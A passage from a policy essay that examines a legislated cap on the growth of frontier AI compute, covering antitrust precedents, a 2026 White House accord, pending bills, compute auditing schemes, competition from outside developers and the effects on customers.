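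An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a way to structure safety talks instead.

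The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most also opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department telling companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that officials would start trading competition against safety, which the engineers' case may forbid and which antitrust agencies aren't qualified to do. At least one would have accepted an exemption. The Chamber published only a selection of the anonymous answers, so they show some of the views specialists hold but not how common each one is.

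Guidance might make it safer for labs to share test methods or information about dangerous behaviour, but it would probably do little for a pact meant to save money.

### Asking the government for a limit

A law that caps every lab's compute avoids the problem because each lab obeys the law and needs no promise from its rivals. US companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had jointly campaigned for laws to hold back the trucking industry. It held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from seeking legislation together, even if their aim is to hurt a rival.

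That protection covers requests to government, not private deals made alongside them. In 1988 the Court refused it to makers of steel electrical conduit who packed a private standards association's meeting to keep out a plastic alternative. In 1940 it had rejected oil companies' argument that they could jointly prop up prices because federal officials had acquiesced. Labs that set a limit through an industry body, or with only an official's informal approval, could therefore still break the law.

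The plaintiffs in the subscribers' case accept the distinction. They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption.

Labs could therefore lawfully ask Congress for a compute growth cap, even if they wanted it only to save money. So fear of antitrust law doesn't fully explain why they haven't asked for one, although a company that did would risk being accused of wanting a government-run cartel.

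### The accord and the bills

The main instrument in force is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

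The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan points out that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns too, though the accord's commitments concern safety controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. It also compares three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

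| | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed | Company staff, outside auditors, board committees | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
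| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Regulator could require limits on growth in capabilities or inputs |

None of these is a compute growth cap, but the SAFE AI Act draft comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Computing power is the most obvious input, so the centre could probably impose a cap, but the draft doesn't require one. The centre could instead limit capabilities without restricting chip purchases.

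The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Before the regulator had power to set a cap, labs could commit to most of the spending that a cap might have saved, unless the law also dealt with existing contracts.

### What an inspector would count

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that supporters of pacing have not settled what it means or how to enforce it, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if they don't. Compute has some advantages for enforcement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have much of it.

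Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes. They want standards that are hard to game and don't discourage companies from reducing risk. If a cap counted the compute that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses, for example, the company would have a reason to monitor less.

An inspector also has to choose between counting operations and counting chips. Chips are easier to count, but the same chip can do very different amounts of work. A lab that raised its chips from 15 to 35 per cent of their maximum speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for the main stage of training, would get 2.3 times as many operations from the same number of chip-hours. A limit on chip-hours would therefore not restrict this gain. A limit on operations would, but inspectors would have to rely more on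 the lab's own records to enforce it.

The AI Futures Project's plan for reallocating compute includes the most detailed auditing scheme. Larsen and Dean propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours, type of chip, time, user or owner, and the model and data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify it. For customer traffic, the company would also record whether it later trained on the results.

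The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then separate research that improves capabilities from all other work. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting for work would go into their own category, so that the company couldn't easily describe busy chips as spare.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the conversion rates, unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the report.

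A growth cap could use the same records, but it would need totals as well as percentages.

Larsen and Dean think this basic version isn't reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure, though the system has not yet faced such pressure. They worry most about companies using outside compute or misclassifying capability research. Companies could do either without lying outright, since many projects improve safety and capabilities together.

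An error of 6 per cent would weaken the financial case only slightly. If one lab in the example could hide 6 units of spending above its limit of 100, it would keep about 206 instead of 200, so the gain from cheating would fall from 50 to 6. If all three did it, each would keep 194, still far more than the 100 it keeps in the race. A lab that hid 6 per cent every year would have slightly more compute than the cap allowed, but its compute would grow no faster after the first year.

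The same error could matter more for safety. If the error is 6 per cent of total compute, a company under a 15 per cent limit on capability research might use 21 per cent, two fifths more than the rule permits.

### Rented chips and outside auditors

Because some labs rent their chips, a cap should count compute against the company that directs the work, whoever owns the data centre. When Anthropic trains a model in a data centre rented from xAI, that compute should count towards Anthropic's limit. Compute that Microsoft uses to run an OpenAI model for its own customers should not count as OpenAI's research.

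Renting chips makes some forms of cheating easier to catch, because the cloud company has its own record of how many chip-hours it sold, which an auditor can compare with the lab's database. When a lab owns its chips, as Google mostly does, no outside company has a matching record, so an auditor might instead compare the database with chip deliveries and electricity use.

A lab could still divide a large training run between several suppliers, or rent chips through another company. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) examines how developers might split or alter their work to avoid regulation, and concludes that cloud companies could probably help detect it. For that to work, the rule would have to require suppliers to identify the real customer and report unusual patterns, and stop them from hiding work for labs they partly own.

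Someone has to check each lab's reports without passing its secrets to competitors. AI Futures Project prefers independent or government auditors who have the same access as employees. Government auditors could more easily compel a company to cooperate, while independent ones already work inside some labs. Labs that pay their auditors should not be free to replace one who finds a breach.

AI Futures Project also thinks that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if penalties were harsh. A large training run needs many people, any of whom might report it. The risk of being reported is lower if AI agents do most of the work, so the record of which agent started each job could become more important over time.

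Existing penalties are far too small to deter cheating. California's SB 53, which requires transparency from companies that train the largest models, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. In the three-lab example, the gain from cheating is half the spending limit. If a lab's limit were $20 billion, the fine would need to exceed $10 billion, or a larger sum if auditors might miss the breach. Larsen and Dean would start by putting the compute reports in the safety documents that SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial statements or another channel where a false report brings serious liability.

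### Developers outside the cap

A US law might not bind Chinese developers, and it could not recall open-weight models already in circulation. If customers switch to models from uncapped developers, the capped labs could lose more in sales than they save on compute.

In the original example, the cap reduces the three labs' total spending from 600 to 300. As a group, they are therefore better off with the cap unless it causes them to lose more than 300 of the 900 in sales, or a third of the market, to outsiders. If the labs' spending also enlarges the market, this threshold is lower. At b = 0.5, cutting their spending by 300 already reduces their sales by 150, so they would prefer the race if outsiders took more than another 150.

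An individual lab may turn against the cap sooner. Each lab saves 100, so one that loses more than that will want to race again even if the other two are still gaining. Labs that sell simple, cheap services are probably the most likely to reach that point, because open-weight models can replace those services most easily.

To see how long this might take, suppose outsiders begin with 5 per cent of the market, shares follow compute, and the outsiders' compute doubles each year relative to the capped labs'. Their share would rise to about 10 per cent after one year, 17 after two, 30 after three and 46 after four. If the cap still saved the three labs 300 a year, it would become a net loss for them partway through the fourth year. If the outsiders' compute grew only as fast as the capped labs', this would never happen.

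AI Futures Project estimates that the US capabilities lead over China is about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on training on the outputs of American models and on methods discovered in the United States. A growth cap would let US labs keep improving, so by this reasoning the lead should last longer than a year. How much longer depends on how tight the cap is and how much Chinese developers can do without learning from American models.

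The leading US labs' closed models already have only a minority of OpenRouter's traffic. But much of the rest goes to cheap models, so outsiders may still be below the threshold in revenue.

A cap could even help the outsiders. If US labs order fewer chips, prices fall for other buyers. If a lab ends a rental contract, the cloud company can use those chips to run an open-weight model. Export controls limit this benefit for Chinese companies, but only if officials know where chips end up. Hashim and colleagues report that in December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

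The government could apply the cap to every model sold in the United States, including foreign ones. That would protect the capped labs' domestic sales from models offered by large cloud companies, which a regulator can inspect. But the rule couldn't easily stop a business from downloading an open-weight model and running it privately, and it wouldn't protect the labs' sales abroad.

Another answer is to lift the cap if outsiders get too close. AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That might reassure people who fear losing the lead, but it would weaken the financial case for the cap, since a lab that might have to resume racing at short notice would want to keep plenty of chips ready.

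An international agreement would deal with more of the problem. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible option, shared testing before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each country's ability to deter the other.

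Missile treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles. Governments can hide data centres and chips far better than a private lab can, so AI Futures Project expects an international limit to need stronger tools than a domestic one, including devices that monitor data-centre networks. China and the United States have started to build channels for cooperation. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

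### What customers could lose

Competition between labs gives customers better models, often at lower prices. A cap could make the labs richer by taking some of that benefit away. In the three-lab example with b at 0, extra spending adds nothing to the labs' combined revenue, but customers may still get much more for their money. If the extra 300 spent in the race produces improvements worth 500 to customers, the cap saves the labs 300 but leaves labs and customers combined 200 worse off.

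Subscribers made a related complaint in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), claiming that an earlier restriction, in an agreement Microsoft imposed on OpenAI, had inflated the price of ChatGPT. They said the price per token had reached 100 to 200 times what competitors charged during a price war in February 2025. These are one side's allegations, and the restriction was private, but the case illustrates why customers might not welcome limits on a lab's ability to expand.

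Society could also lose economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases if AI progress slows, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute nevertheless supports moving resources away from automated AI research if that research passes a threshold of serious risk. Some of the computing power could then serve customers and help businesses find new uses for existing models.

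That is the best reply to the objection about customers. While labs are short of chips, moving compute from research to customers would let people use good models more, perhaps more cheaply, even if the next model arrived later. Gan cautions that his model leaves out prices and demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. The answer probably differs between a programmer who keeps hitting usage limits and a scientist whose problem is still too hard for any model.

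But the reply conflicts with the financial argument for a cap, because labs that save money by buying fewer chips have less capacity to serve customers.

The labs might not keep all the savings from a cap. If it left their models nearly equal in quality, they might compete harder on price. Customers would receive part of the money that had gone to chipmakers, which would make the cap fairer to customers but less attractive to the labs. A regulator would have to watch for price fixing, because a cap that required labs to share detailed figures on their computing power would also make it easier for them to coordinate in other ways.

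Customers also share the danger from AI, so a longer wait for better models may be worth it to them if it substantially lowers the chance of a disaster. A court hearing an antitrust case may not be allowed to weigh that benefit against the delay, but Congress can, which is another reason to have legislators set the limit. Legislators would have little reason to make customers wait if the only benefit they were shown was that a cap would save the labs money.
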